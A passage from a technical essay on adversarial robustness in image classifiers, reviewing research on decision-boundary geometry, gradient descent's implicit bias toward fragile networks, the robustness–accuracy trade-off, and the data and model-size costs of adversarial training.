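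−σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

of an error. With σ = 0.1 and 1% errors, this distance is 0.23, while the noise itself has a typical length of 5.54.

The guarantee covers the noisy copies but not the original photograph. For example, a classifier might be wrong only on copies whose noise is unusually large, so that its errors form a shell around the photograph. With the same σ and error rate, the shell would begin about 5.7 away from the photograph, yet half of the noisy copies would be within 0.17 of the shell. Finding out whether a clean photograph has errors nearby therefore requires measurement.

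For each test image, Ford and colleagues estimated the noise level σ at which a network made 1% errors, then used PGD to search for the error nearest the clean image. Across several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, most of the distances they found were close to 2.33σ, the distance a flat boundary predicts.

One ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda picture "miniature poodle" when the noise had σ = 0.08 and a typical length of 31.4. If the boundary between the two labels were flat, the nearest "miniature poodle" error would be at a distance of 0.246 from the original picture, and a search found one at 0.189. An attack that allowed any wrong label found an error at 0.024, so the estimate for one wrong label can be far larger than the distance to the nearest error of any kind.

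Five networks were already close to the theoretical limit of robustness on noisy copies of images. They can become much more robust on these copies only by making far fewer errors under noise, which is hard. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with noise of σ = 0.15, and it labelled 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

"Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise" concludes that adversarial examples are no closer to ordinary inputs than we should expect from the errors that networks make under noise. This is good evidence that a strangely shaped decision boundary isn't needed to explain them. It doesn't explain why networks make so many more errors under noise than people do.

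The relationship also has exceptions. The errors of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network were farther from the inputs than a flat boundary would imply, and an adversarially trained MNIST network became more robust to small changes without becoming more accurate under noise. But defences known to have merely hidden their gradients didn't improve accuracy under noise either, so a simple noise test would have been a useful warning.

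### Which solution gradient descent prefers

A robust classifier may exist for a problem and still not be the one that training finds. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, prove that this happens in a class of small networks. Their networks have two layers and compute

N(x) = Σ vⱼ · max(0, wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

The answer is the sign of N(x). Each term in N(x) is one unit, with weights wⱼ, a bias bⱼ and an output weight vⱼ. The ReLU function, max(0, ·), keeps a unit's output at zero unless its input is above zero.

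The proof treats training as gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. It uses one of two common losses that keep falling as the scores grow, so the weights go on growing even after the network gets every training example right. Their proportions settle down, however. Earlier work by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky shows that they approach a point satisfying the first-order conditions for a solution to this problem:

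minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢN(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i

Here θ contains all the weights and biases, and yᵢ is the label, +1 or −1. Roughly, training minimizes the size of the weights while giving every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. This is only approximate because training reaches a point that satisfies the KKT conditions for this problem, and such a point may not be the true minimum.

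Researchers call this kind of preference an implicit bias because it isn't an explicit part of the loss. In a linear classifier, the bias favours robustness, since smaller weights that give the same scores put the boundary further from the training examples. In a two-layer network, the bias can favour less robust solutions.

Vardi and colleagues illustrate this with a simple data set. Take 10,000 dimensions and 10,000 training examples, where example i has the value 100 in coordinate i and zero everywhere else. The first 5,000 examples have the label +1 and the rest −1. Two networks with one unit per coordinate both fit these examples:

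| | Output of unit j | Sum of squared weights and biases | Change needed to flip an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust network | max(0, xⱼ/50 − 1) | about 20,004 | at least 50 |
| Fragile network | max(0, xⱼ/100) | about 10,001 | under 2.83 |

Each unit's output is weighted +1 or −1 by the label of its example, so both networks give every training example a score of exactly +1 or −1, matching its label. A unit in the fragile network has an effect as soon as its coordinate rises above zero, while a unit in the robust network has none until its coordinate passes 50. Suppose an adversary takes a positive example and adds 0.04 to each of the 5,000 coordinates that belong to negative examples. In the fragile network, their units contribute −5,000 × 0.0004 = −2, and the score falls from 1 to −1. The change has a length of 2.83.

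The robust network needs large biases to keep the other units at zero, but a preference for small weights discourages such biases. The adversary then succeeds by adding up thousands of tiny effects, as in the toy problem with 10,000 weak features.

The general theorem covers m training inputs of length √d in d dimensions. It assumes that they are nearly at right angles to one another and that each class makes up at least a share c of them. If p is the largest dot product between two different inputs, ignoring its sign, then m can be at most (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)). Under these conditions there is a network with m units for which flipping the answer on any training example takes a change proportional to √d. But for every network that satisfies the KKT conditions, a single vector z flips the answer on all of them, with

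length of z at most of order √( d / (c²m) )

The vector z is a multiple of Σ yᵢxᵢ, and the adversary subtracts it from positive examples and adds it to negative ones. If m grows in proportion to d and p stays bounded, the length of z stays bounded as d grows, while the robust network withstands larger and larger changes.

The proof relies on the fact that the KKT conditions make each unit's weight vector a weighted sum of training inputs. For a positive example it has three steps:

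1. The near-right angles force every training example to have a score of exactly 1 on the correct side.
2. Subtracting z lowers the input to every unit with a positive output weight, so the positive part of the score can't increase.
3. Subtracting z also raises the input to every unit with a negative output weight. Some of these inputs may start below zero, but not far below. The first part of the change brings them up to zero, and the rest increases the units' combined output by at least 2, which takes the score from 1 to −1 or lower.

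The vector z can be short because each example contributes only a small piece, about 1/(cm) of its own length. The pieces are nearly at right angles to one another, so their combined length grows with √m rather than m.

The result holds for any number of units and any starting weights, as long as training reaches a low enough loss. Since z depends only on the training data, the same change fools every network trained this way. The theorem also holds for arbitrary labels, so attacks can transfer between networks trained on the same examples even when no pattern in the data would predict the labels of new examples.

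The theorem proves fragility only at the training examples, and only when there are few of them compared with the number of dimensions, d. In experiments with random labels, Vardi and colleagues went well beyond this limit, using d¹·⁵ training examples. A single small change still flipped the network's answer on at least 92% of them, and the size of that change was almost the same whether the network had 100 units or 8,000.

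### Fragile networks that generalise

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the proof to new inputs and larger training sets. The data form k clusters in d dimensions, and every point in a cluster has the same label. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly at right angles to each other, and the points are normally distributed around them. The training set has at least k(ln d)² examples, enough to include some from every cluster.

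Under these conditions, every two-layer ReLU network that gradient flow converges to classifies nearly all new points correctly, however many units it has. But a shift of order √(d/(c²k)), where c is now the smallest share of clusters with either label, changes its answer on nearly all of them. A different network with one unit per cluster is also right on nearly all new points, and changing its answers takes a shift longer than √d/8. When c is fixed and the number of clusters grows, the ratio of the second shift to the first grows without limit.

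Near a typical point, only one unit of the robust network is active, so the output depends on the direction of a single cluster. The trained network's output depends on all k directions, much like that of a linear classifier that adds up the evidence for every cluster.

Lack of data doesn't explain the fragility, because the training set contains enough information for even a very simple method to produce a robust classifier. Frei and colleagues compare the trained network with the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each new input the label of the closest training example. When the clusters are tight, this rule is also right on nearly all new points, and flipping its answer takes a change proportional to √d.

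The setting is still narrow, with two-layer networks and classes that a linear classifier could separate, and the result matters only when there are many nearly perpendicular clusters. Photographs may not have this structure. The theorem therefore shows that gradient descent can be biased toward a fragile solution, but not how much of image classifiers' fragility comes from this bias.

*Feature Averaging* (2024) studies the same kind of clustered data and attributes the fragility to a tendency of gradient descent to average features together.

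### Changing the activation function

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, argue that a small change to the network can reverse the preference. Like Frei and colleagues, they consider K clusters grouped into two classes, but with centres at exact right angles and of length 1. They replace the output of each ReLU unit with

max(0, w·x)ᵖ / ‖w‖ᵖ⁻¹

For p = 1 this is ordinary ReLU without a bias. For larger p, and inputs of length 1, it equals the ReLU output multiplied by the cosine of the angle between x and w, raised to the power p − 1. The unit then responds strongly only to inputs pointing in nearly the same direction as its weights, so during training it tends to line up with one cluster rather than the average of several.

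One classifier has a unit for the average direction of each class, and another has a unit for each cluster centre and uses p = 2 or more. Both are right on nearly all new points when the clusters are tight. The first fails under a change slightly longer than 1/√K, while the second withstands changes of length up to about 0.71, however many clusters there are.

Suppose there are 100 clusters, 50 in each class, and the input is the centre of a positive cluster. An adversary moves it by 0.01 against every positive centre and by 0.01 towards every negative one, a change of length 0.1. The first classifier adds the projections onto the positive centres, giving 1 − 50 × 0.01 = 0.5, and subtracts the total for the negative centres, also 0.5. Its score falls from 1 to 0, so any further push in the same direction makes it wrong. With p = 3, the second classifier's score is 0.99³ − 50 × 0.01³, or about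 0.97, because cubing barely changes the one large projection but makes the many small ones negligible.

The robustness theorem applies to these two constructed classifiers. Min and Vidal conjecture that training leads to them, and support this with a partial analysis and experiments. The analysis covers an early phase of training from very small weights, on a data set containing only the cluster centres. It shows that ordinary ReLU units near the average direction of their class stay near it, while for p of 3 or more, units that start away from the average don't get closer to it. In simulations with 10 clusters in 1,000 dimensions, networks with p = 1 learned the class averages, while networks with p = 3 learned every centre and were much more robust.

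The change also helped on real images. Min and Vidal trained small networks to tell odd digits from even ones in MNIST, and to sort objects into ten artificial groups using features from a pretrained image network. Increasing p made the networks more robust without reducing their accuracy on unaltered images. But the units trained on MNIST did not learn individual digits, so the theory doesn't fully explain the improvement there. The experiments also don't show that the same change would make a deep classifier robust.

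*On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) approaches the speed of gradient descent from the perspective of robustness. It cites *Gradient flow provably learns robust classifiers for orthonormal GMMs*, which, judging by its title, proves that gradient flow learns robust classifiers when the clusters have perpendicular centres of equal length, the arrangement that Min and Vidal consider.

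The training results matter more than the geometric ones for arguments about selection. On the distributions it covers, a geometric bound applies to every classifier with a given error rate, so it gives no reason to think that training missed a better classifier with the same error rate. In the cluster problem, a robust classifier exists that fits the training data and is right on nearly all new points, but gradient flow on an ordinary ReLU network still converges to a fragile one. If Min and Vidal's conjecture holds, changing the activation function is enough to make training produce the robust classifier with the same data and measure of success.

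## Whether robustness must cost accuracy

Training against an adversary usually makes a classifier less accurate on unaltered images. Tsipras and colleagues measured the loss by training the same kind of network on CIFAR-10 against adversaries of different strengths:

| Largest change per value | Ordinary network, robust accuracy | Adversarially trained network, robust accuracy | Adversarially trained network, standard accuracy |
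|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.99% | 69.92% | 89.64% |
| 4/255 | 0.08% | 57.79% | 86.54% |
| 8/255 | 0.00% | 41.93% | 79.57% |

The ordinary network's standard accuracy was 92.20%, so protecting against changes of 8/255 lowered it by more than 12 percentage points. Training on a half-and-half mixture of altered and unaltered images recovered about five of those points, but robust accuracy fell to 37.56%. On MNIST, adversarial training with a limit of 0.1 per pixel did not lower standard accuracy. The adversarially trained network classified 99.36% of unaltered digits correctly, and the ordinary one 99.31%.

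Some of the loss of accuracy on photographs may be unavoidable, because no classifier could be both robust and as accurate as a standard one. Or such a classifier may exist, but current training methods fail to find it.

### A distribution where the cost is unavoidable

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a distribution for which they proved that robustness must reduce accuracy. The label y and the d weak features are as in the earlier example with 10,000 features, except that each weak feature has mean ηy instead of 0.03y. The construction adds one strong feature, which equals y with probability p ≥ 1/2 and −y otherwise.

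The adversary may shift each feature by up to 2η. If 2η is below 1, this is too little to reverse the strong feature. But subtracting 2ηy from all the weak features gives them exactly the distribution they have under the opposite label, as in the earlier example.

Take any classifier, and let

- u be the probability that it contradicts both kinds of feature when they point to the same label
- v be the probability that it follows the strong feature when the weak ones point the other way.

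Here the weak features "point to" the label whose distribution they come from, and both probabilities are averages over the two labels. On unaltered inputs the weak features always point to y, and the strong feature does so with probability p. The classifier is therefore wrong with probability

standard error = p·u + (1 − p)·v

After the attack the weak features point to −y. The classifier is right if the strong feature is right and it follows that feature, or if the strong feature is wrong and it contradicts everything:

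accuracy under attack = p·v + (1 − p)·u

If the standard error is at most δ, the first equation gives v ≤ (δ − p·u)/(1 − p). Putting this into the second gives

accuracy under attack ≤ δ·p/(1 − p) − u·(2p − 1)/(1 − p)

The last term can only lower the limit, because p is at least one half. Robust accuracy can't exceed accuracy under this one attack, so it is also at most δ·p/(1 − p).

For p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, consider 1,000 unaltered inputs. The strong feature is wrong on 50 of them. A classifier with 99% accuracy makes 10 errors, so it can follow the strong feature in at most 10 of those 50 conflicts, or one in five. The attack creates the same kind of conflict on the 950 inputs where the strong feature is right. The classifier still follows that feature at most one time in five, so it is right on at most 190 of the 1,000 inputs, or 19%.

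For each percentage point that standard accuracy falls, the limit on robust accuracy rises by 19 points. The limit is 1.9% at 99.9% standard accuracy and 76% at 96%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% on both measures.

More data doesn't help, because the bound applies to every classifier. Tsipras and colleagues also worked out the linear classifier that results from minimising a common loss, which penalises both wrong answers and narrowly right ones. For η of at least 4/√d and p of at most 0.975, minimising the ordinary loss gives more than 99% standard accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. Minimising the loss under attack gives standard and robust accuracy both equal to p.

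Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, object that this adversary can change the true label. They count an alteration as adversarial only if the original label is still the most probable one for the altered input. The construction fails that test. With p = 0.95 and η = 3/√d, the strong feature usually favours the original label by 19 to 1 after the attack, while the weak features of a typical input favour the opposite label by about 66 million to 1. Someone who knew the distribution and saw only the altered input would therefore choose the opposite label, as the accurate classifier does. The bound is still correct, but it applies to photographs only if an invisible change can turn an image that probably shows a dog, given the data distribution, into one that probably shows a cat.

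### Errors near the boundary

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split robust error, the share of inputs on which a classifier isn't robustly right, into two parts:

robust error = ordinary error + boundary error

The ordinary error is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but would get wrong after some permitted change, because those inputs lie too close to its decision boundary.

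Robust error is the sum of ordinary error and boundary error, which is the share of inputs that are classified correctly but lie within ε of the classifier's decision boundary. Reducing one can increase the other. Suppose the input is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the correct label switches between −1 and +1 at intervals of ε. A classifier that follows every switch has no ordinary error, but every input lies within ε of a switch, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers +1 is wrong half the time, but it has no decision boundary, so its robust error is also 50%.

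Their training method, TRADES, minimises the average over the training examples of

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · (largest value of L(f(x), f(x′)) over all permitted x′)

The first term penalises wrong answers on unaltered inputs. The second penalises any difference between the outputs for x and for an altered version x′, whether or not the answer for x is right. The weight 1/λ sets the balance between them. In the switching example, a weight close to zero leads to the classifier that follows every switch, and a very large weight leads to the constant classifier.

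For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to about 8/255, the weight had this effect:

| Weight 1/λ | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy (20 attack steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Giving up the first four points of standard accuracy raised robust accuracy by 18 points, but giving up the next five raised it by only six. On MNIST, the same range of weights lowered standard accuracy only from 99.41% to 99.16%.

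With a larger CIFAR-10 network and a weight of 6, TRADES reached 84.92% standard and 56.61% robust accuracy, while Mądry and colleagues' model reached 87.30% and 47.04% under a similar attack. TRADES had 2.4 points more ordinary error but 12 points less boundary error.

The formula is true of every classifier by definition, and both errors can be zero if the classes are far enough apart, so it doesn't imply that engineers must choose between accuracy and robustness.

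### Classes that lie far apart

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how far apart the classes are in four image collections. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference between corresponding pixel values, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. If images from different classes are always more than 2ε apart, changing each pixel value by at most ε cannot turn two images from different classes into the same image.

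| Images | Usual limit ε | 2ε | Smallest distance between training images of different classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 |

The last two rows leave out a few duplicates and very noisy images. Distances from test images to training images of other classes were slightly larger.

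Yang and colleagues then proved that enough separation makes a perfect classifier possible. Suppose all classes are at least 2r apart. A classifier can measure the distance from its input to the nearest possible member of each class and pick the closest class. A picture of a cat is at distance 0 from the cat class and at least 2r from every other class. A change smaller than r alters each of these distances by less than r, so the cat class is still closest. The classifier therefore has 100% standard accuracy and 100% robust accuracy against any change smaller than r.

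"A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness" concludes that the trade-off in image classification isn't intrinsic, and replies directly to Tsipras and colleagues. The normal distributions in their example overlap, so its classes aren't separated, and their bound on robust accuracy holds only if the adversary is strong enough to cover the distance between the class means.

This goes further than the measurements allow. The proof requires separation between all possible images, while the measurements cover only the images in a collection, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. In many dimensions the difference is very large. Suppose someone drew 60,000 examples from the construction of Tsipras and colleagues, with 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03. The chance that any two examples with opposite labels would lie within a distance of 3 is less than 1 in 10¹⁴⁰. That distance is 50 times the adversary's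 limit of 0.06. The sample would pass the separation test by a wider margin than any of the four image collections, even though no accurate and robust classifier exists for that distribution. Some function would classify all 60,000 examples and all their permitted alterations correctly, but it would fail on new ones. The measurements therefore show that these collections give no evidence of an unavoidable trade-off, but they don't show that photographs have none.

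A robust classifier may be impossible to learn even when one exists. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves this for a family of artificial distributions. In each, the sign of one fragile coordinate always gives the label. The robust coordinates also determine the label, but through a rule that varies between distributions. A classifier with 100% robust accuracy exists for every distribution in the family, and a simple learner reaches 100% standard accuracy using the fragile coordinate. Yet every learning method averages less than 51% robust accuracy across the family, because the training examples don't contain enough information about the rule.

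### The effect of limited data

The networks that Yang and colleagues trained generalised poorly to new images. After adversarial training on CIFAR-10, one network had about 93% robust accuracy on the training images but only 43.5% on test images. They added dropout, which switches off random units during training and discourages memorisation. On SVHN, it raised a TRADES network's standard accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% and its robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. Since both scores rose, the network without dropout can't have been at the limit of an unavoidable trade-off. Dropout helped less on CIFAR-10, where it slightly lowered the robust accuracy of the adversarially trained network.

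It may seem odd that training on altered images with correct labels could make a classifier less accurate. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, show how it can happen in a linear model with three weights. The learner picks the smallest weights that fit its data exactly. As an illustration, let the true weights be (1, 0, 1):

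1. The only training input is (0, 0, 1), with the correct target 1. The learner chooses the weights (0, 0, 1), so only the first is wrong.
2. A second input, (1, 1, 0), also has the correct target 1. The smallest weights that fit both inputs are (0.5, 0.5, 1). The first weight has improved, but the second, which was right, is now wrong.
3. Suppose that the first two coordinates of new inputs are uncorrelated, with mean squares of 1 and 10. The average squared error has risen from 1 to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.75.

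A third input, such as (1, 0, 0), would determine all three weights and reduce the error to zero. The harm came from having too little data to determine the remaining weights, and from a preference for small weights that didn't suit the distribution.

Adversarial training may do similar damage, by fitting the surroundings of each training image while reducing accuracy elsewhere. If so, the drop in accuracy should shrink as the training set grows, and Raghunathan and colleagues found that it did on CIFAR-10. Tsipras and colleagues had reported a seemingly opposite trend, in which adversarial training improved standard accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, and reduced it when there were many. Both trends could occur, over different ranges of training set size. Raghunathan and colleagues describe concurrent theoretical work in which the drop in accuracy from resisting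 a weak adversary first grows with the amount of data and then disappears. Against an adversary strong enough to change the right answer, the drop remains even with infinite data.

Robust self-training is one remedy for the trade-off between robustness and accuracy. An ordinary network, trained on the labelled images, labels a large collection of unlabelled ones, and a second network then trains adversarially on both sets. For linear regression without noise and with unlimited unlabelled data, this method provably removes the trade-off, because its standard error is no higher than the ordinary solution's and its robust error equals its standard error.

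On CIFAR-10 they used 500,000 unlabelled photographs and changes of up to 8/255. Each cell gives standard accuracy and then robust accuracy:

| Training | Labelled images only | With the extra photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2%, 0.8% | 96.4%, 0.3% |
| Adversarial | 87.3%, 45.8% | 91.8%, 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0%, 55.4% | 89.7%, 63.1% |

The extra photographs improved both scores of both robust methods. They also helped the ordinary network, so each robust method should be compared with an ordinary network trained on the same data. The gap in standard accuracy between them shrank from 7.9 to 4.6 points for adversarial training and from 11.2 to 6.7 for TRADES. These reductions of about 40% are well short of the complete removal that the linear theorem implies.

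The loss of standard accuracy also depends on the perturbation set. When the adversary could only rotate images by up to 30 degrees and shift them by about a tenth of their width, robust training raised accuracy under attack from 0.2% to 73.9% and standard accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%.

Raghunathan and colleagues also argue that the trade-off should disappear with enough data, because human vision is both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues had already partly answered this argument by noting that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks use brittle features that people ignore. Human vision shows that robustness is compatible with human-level accuracy, but the last few points of accuracy that networks gain may still depend on brittle features.

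### Realistic and unrealistic alterations

Stutz and colleagues asked whether an adversarial example could still have come from the data distribution. This is hard to decide for photographs, so they generated images of the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating them at random. They knew exactly which images this process could produce.

Adversarial examples from projected gradient descent were not among the realistic images that the process could produce. The nearest realistic image was almost always the original letter, so the attack had moved almost directly away from the realistic images. The researchers then searched for errors among realistic images by changing the rotation, scale and other settings instead of the pixels, and found some, though with more difficulty. These errors became rarer as networks trained on more letters and did better on the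 test set, and training against them raised standard accuracy. The success rate of the pixel attacks on normally trained networks barely changed with test error.

These results help to show that a trade-off is unavoidable only if a permitted change can turn a realistic input of one class into a realistic input of another, as happens in the construction of Tsipras and colleagues and in the example with the switching labels. A classifier's labels for unrealistic images don't affect its standard accuracy, so in principle it can label them robustly without losing accuracy.

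A network needs data to learn the right answers to altered images, even unrealistic ones. Stutz and colleagues attribute the usual loss of accuracy to having to learn seemingly random noise patterns as well as the task itself. On images of letters, adversarial training needed 1.5 to 2 times as many images to match the standard accuracy of normal training. Accuracy may be harder to keep on photographs, because Ilyas and colleagues found that adversarial alterations contain patterns that predict labels in real photographs. A network that learns to ignore these patterns may also lose useful information.

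### The cost in practice

Standard and robust accuracy have both risen since the first adversarially trained models. These are results for CIFAR-10 with changes of up to about 8/255:

| Model | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.30% | 47.04% | PGD, 20 steps |
| TRADES, 2019 | 84.92% | 56.61% | PGD, 20 steps |
| Robust self-training with TRADES, 2020 | 89.7% | 63.1% | PGD, 20 steps |
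| Leading RobustBench model in May 2026 | 93.68% | 73.71% | AutoAttack |

AutoAttack is the harder test, so the last row understates the gain in robust accuracy. The leading model, from 2024, is a very large network trained on many generated images. Changes in training method alone seem to have achieved less. *Robust Alignment* (2026) compares training methods on one small network, under AutoAttack. There, a method from 2020 gives 81.11% standard and 50.09% robust accuracy, and one from 2023 gives 81.90% and 49.40%.

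How much accuracy robust models still lose depends on which ordinary models they are compared with. The leading robust model is about one percentage point less accurate than the much smaller ordinary network on RobustBench, but almost six points less accurate than the best ordinary model. Bunzel therefore compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture, and still found a substantial loss of standard accuracy. The exception was a CIFAR-10 test that limits the Euclidean length of the change, where some robust models were about as accurate as the ordinary reference model or more accurate. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, from June 2026, still calls a modest loss of standard accuracy common in adversarial training.

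### What selection on accuracy favours

Researchers have proved that there is a trade-off between robustness and accuracy for distributions in which permitted changes can move inputs into a region where another label is more likely. No one has shown that photographs have this property under the usual limits on those changes. The effects of dropout and extra data suggest that much of the observed loss of accuracy comes from present methods and limited training sets. Some of the loss may be unavoidable, since it has shrunk but not disappeared.

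When standard and robust accuracy really do trade off, choosing the classifier with the highest standard accuracy selects against robustness. In the construction of Tsipras and colleagues, with p = 0.95, this process would reject a classifier that scores 95% on both standard and robust accuracy in favour of one that scores above 99% on standard accuracy but fails under attack. Stricter selection makes the problem worse, because the limit on robust accuracy falls towards zero as standard accuracy approaches 100%. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) makes a related argument about larger changes of environment, that selecting for accuracy on one distribution favours every predictive correlation, including those that don't hold elsewhere.

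If the classes are separated, a robust classifier and a fragile one can both be right on every unaltered input. Since their accuracy is then the same, which one training produces depends on something else, such as gradient descent's tendency to find small weights.

Choosing among today's classifiers by standard accuracy selects against robustness on photographs, whether or not the trade-off is unavoidable. Of two CIFAR-10 networks from Raghunathan and colleagues, it would favor the one with 96.4% standard accuracy and 0.3% robust accuracy over the one with 91.8% and 58.5%. Better training methods could close the gap in standard accuracy. That would remove the bias against robust classifiers, but it would not create a preference for them.

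## What training against the worst case changes and costs

Standard training lowers the average loss on unaltered images. Adversarial training, in the version that Mądry and colleagues made standard, looks instead for the weights θ that solve

minimise over θ: E [ largest value of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in Δ ]

where E is the average over inputs x and labels y, and L is the loss. The photographs, labels and network design can all stay the same, so comparing the two methods shows how far the criterion of success determines what a network learns. The engineer does add one piece of information, the perturbation set Δ, which amounts to a claim that none of these changes affects the right answer.

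### The training procedure

Training alternates between searching for harmful changes and adjusting the weights:

1. Take a batch of training images with their labels.
2. For each image, start at a random point in the perturbation set and run projected gradient descent (PGD) against the current network. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2 brightness levels, with a limit of 8.
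3. Compute the loss on the altered images, using the original labels.
4. Adjust the weights slightly to lower this loss, treating the alterations as fixed.
5. Repeat with the next batch. When an image comes up again, the search starts afresh, because the network has changed.

Danskin's theorem justifies step 4, even though the worst alteration depends on the weights. When a function is the maximum of several smooth functions and only one of them is largest at a given point, its gradient there is the gradient of that largest function. The theorem doesn't strictly apply, because these networks aren't smooth everywhere and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, but in practice the loss under attack fell steadily.

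The method also depends on PGD finding changes that are nearly the worst possible. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found many different changes with very similar losses. They conjectured that other gradient-based attacks wouldn't do much better. This has held up fairly well for their CIFAR-10 network, since AutoAttack later lowered its accuracy by less than two percentage points from the 45.8% in their own 20-step test.

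Training can only penalise the failures that the search finds, so a weaker search gives a much worse result. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on large one-step alterations, the networks learned to recognise that narrow set of alterations, but did poorly on unaltered images and had no robustness to PGD.

### How the trained networks differ

The training criterion has a large effect on the mechanism a network learns. Given the same photographs and network design, adversarial training usually produces a network with lower standard accuracy and, it seems, less superposition than normal training does. The adversarially trained network usually keeps much of its accuracy under attacks that leave the normally trained one with almost none.

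The gradients of robust networks are also easier for people to interpret, as the Gaussian model of Ilyas and colleagues suggests. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) attacked a very robust CIFAR-10 network and found that some of the altered images clearly showed an object of the wrong class. The attack mostly follows the network's gradients, so at least some of those gradients must point towards shapes that people recognise.

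Images altered to fool a robust network are also more likely to fool other networks. Mądry and colleagues' robust network was right on 86.0% of images altered to fool a normally trained copy, but on only 64.2% of images altered to fool another robust copy. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports the same pattern across 36 models. A likely reason is that robust networks rely on patterns that other networks also use, so an alteration that fools one often fools others. The paper warns that making one model more robust could make others easier to attack.

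### More examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that learning a robust classifier can take far more examples than learning an accurate one. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is normally distributed with mean yθ and standard deviation σ in each of d features. The vector θ has length about √d, and σ is proportional to d^(1/4). One training example is then enough for 99% standard accuracy. For robustness to shifts of up to ε per feature, with ε a small constant, the number of examples n must satisfy

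n ≥ c · ε²√d / log d

for some constant c, whatever the learning method. A simple average of the examples succeeds with an n of order ε²√d, so the bound is nearly exact.

For example, consider 10,000 features with σ = 5, where each entry of θ is +1 or −1 and the learner has to discover which. The learner multiplies a single training example by its label and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. These weights are mostly noise, but the noise largely cancels on a new input, and the classifier is right about 99.99% of the time. An adversary that shifts each feature by 0.5 can exploit every weight, including the noise, which reduces accuracy to below 0.01%. Averaging ten examples removes enough noise to raise robust accuracy to about 99.6%. With 100 million features and σ = 50, one example still gives high standard accuracy, but the learner has to average roughly 500 examples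 to withstand the same shift.

*The four worlds hypothesis* (2019), a set of lecture notes, gives a short proof that no learning method can avoid this drawback. Suppose θ is random. After n examples, the learner's best estimate of each entry of θ has a typical size of √(n/(σ² + n)), which is small when n is much smaller than σ². If all the estimates are smaller than ε, the adversary can cancel them. Given only the n examples, altered inputs from the two classes then have the same distribution, so no classifier can do better than chance on average.

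How many extra examples robust training needs depends on the data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose features are all exactly +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to become robust, but a classifier that first rounds every feature back to +1 or −1 needs only one, because rounding removes small shifts. MNIST digits are mostly pure black or white, and adding a similar rounding step greatly reduced the number of digits needed for robust training. Colour photographs can't be simplified this way, and for them the theory suggests that robust accuracy should keep improving with more data after standard accuracy has levelled off. Schmidt and colleagues found this pattern for the house numbers in SVHN.

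### More parameters

Robust networks may also have to be larger. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small MNIST networks against PGD, the networks gave every image the same label, although standard training made networks of the same size accurate.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a general bound on the size of smooth models. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the most that a model's output can change per unit of distance between inputs. Suppose a model with p parameters fits n training points in d dimensions, and its mean squared error is lower than the variance s² of the noise in the labels by at least some margin τ. Then, up to logarithmic factors,

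Lipschitz constant ≥ (τ/s) · √(nd/p)

When a model has as many parameters as training points (p = n), which is generally enough just to fit them, the lower bound on its Lipschitz constant grows as √d. To keep the Lipschitz constant from growing with d, the model needs on the order of nd parameters. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, so nd is about 47 million. Ignoring constant factors, the lower bound is 28 times higher for a model with 60,000 parameters than for one with 47 million.

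The proof relies on counting the functions a model can represent. In many high-dimensional distributions, a smooth function takes nearly the same value almost everywhere, so a fixed function with Lipschitz constant K has only about an exp(−d/K²) chance of fitting a random label, and about an exp(−nd/K²) chance of fitting n of them. A model with p parameters can represent roughly eᵖ meaningfully different functions, so p must be at least about nd/K² for one of them to have a realistic chance of fitting all n labels.

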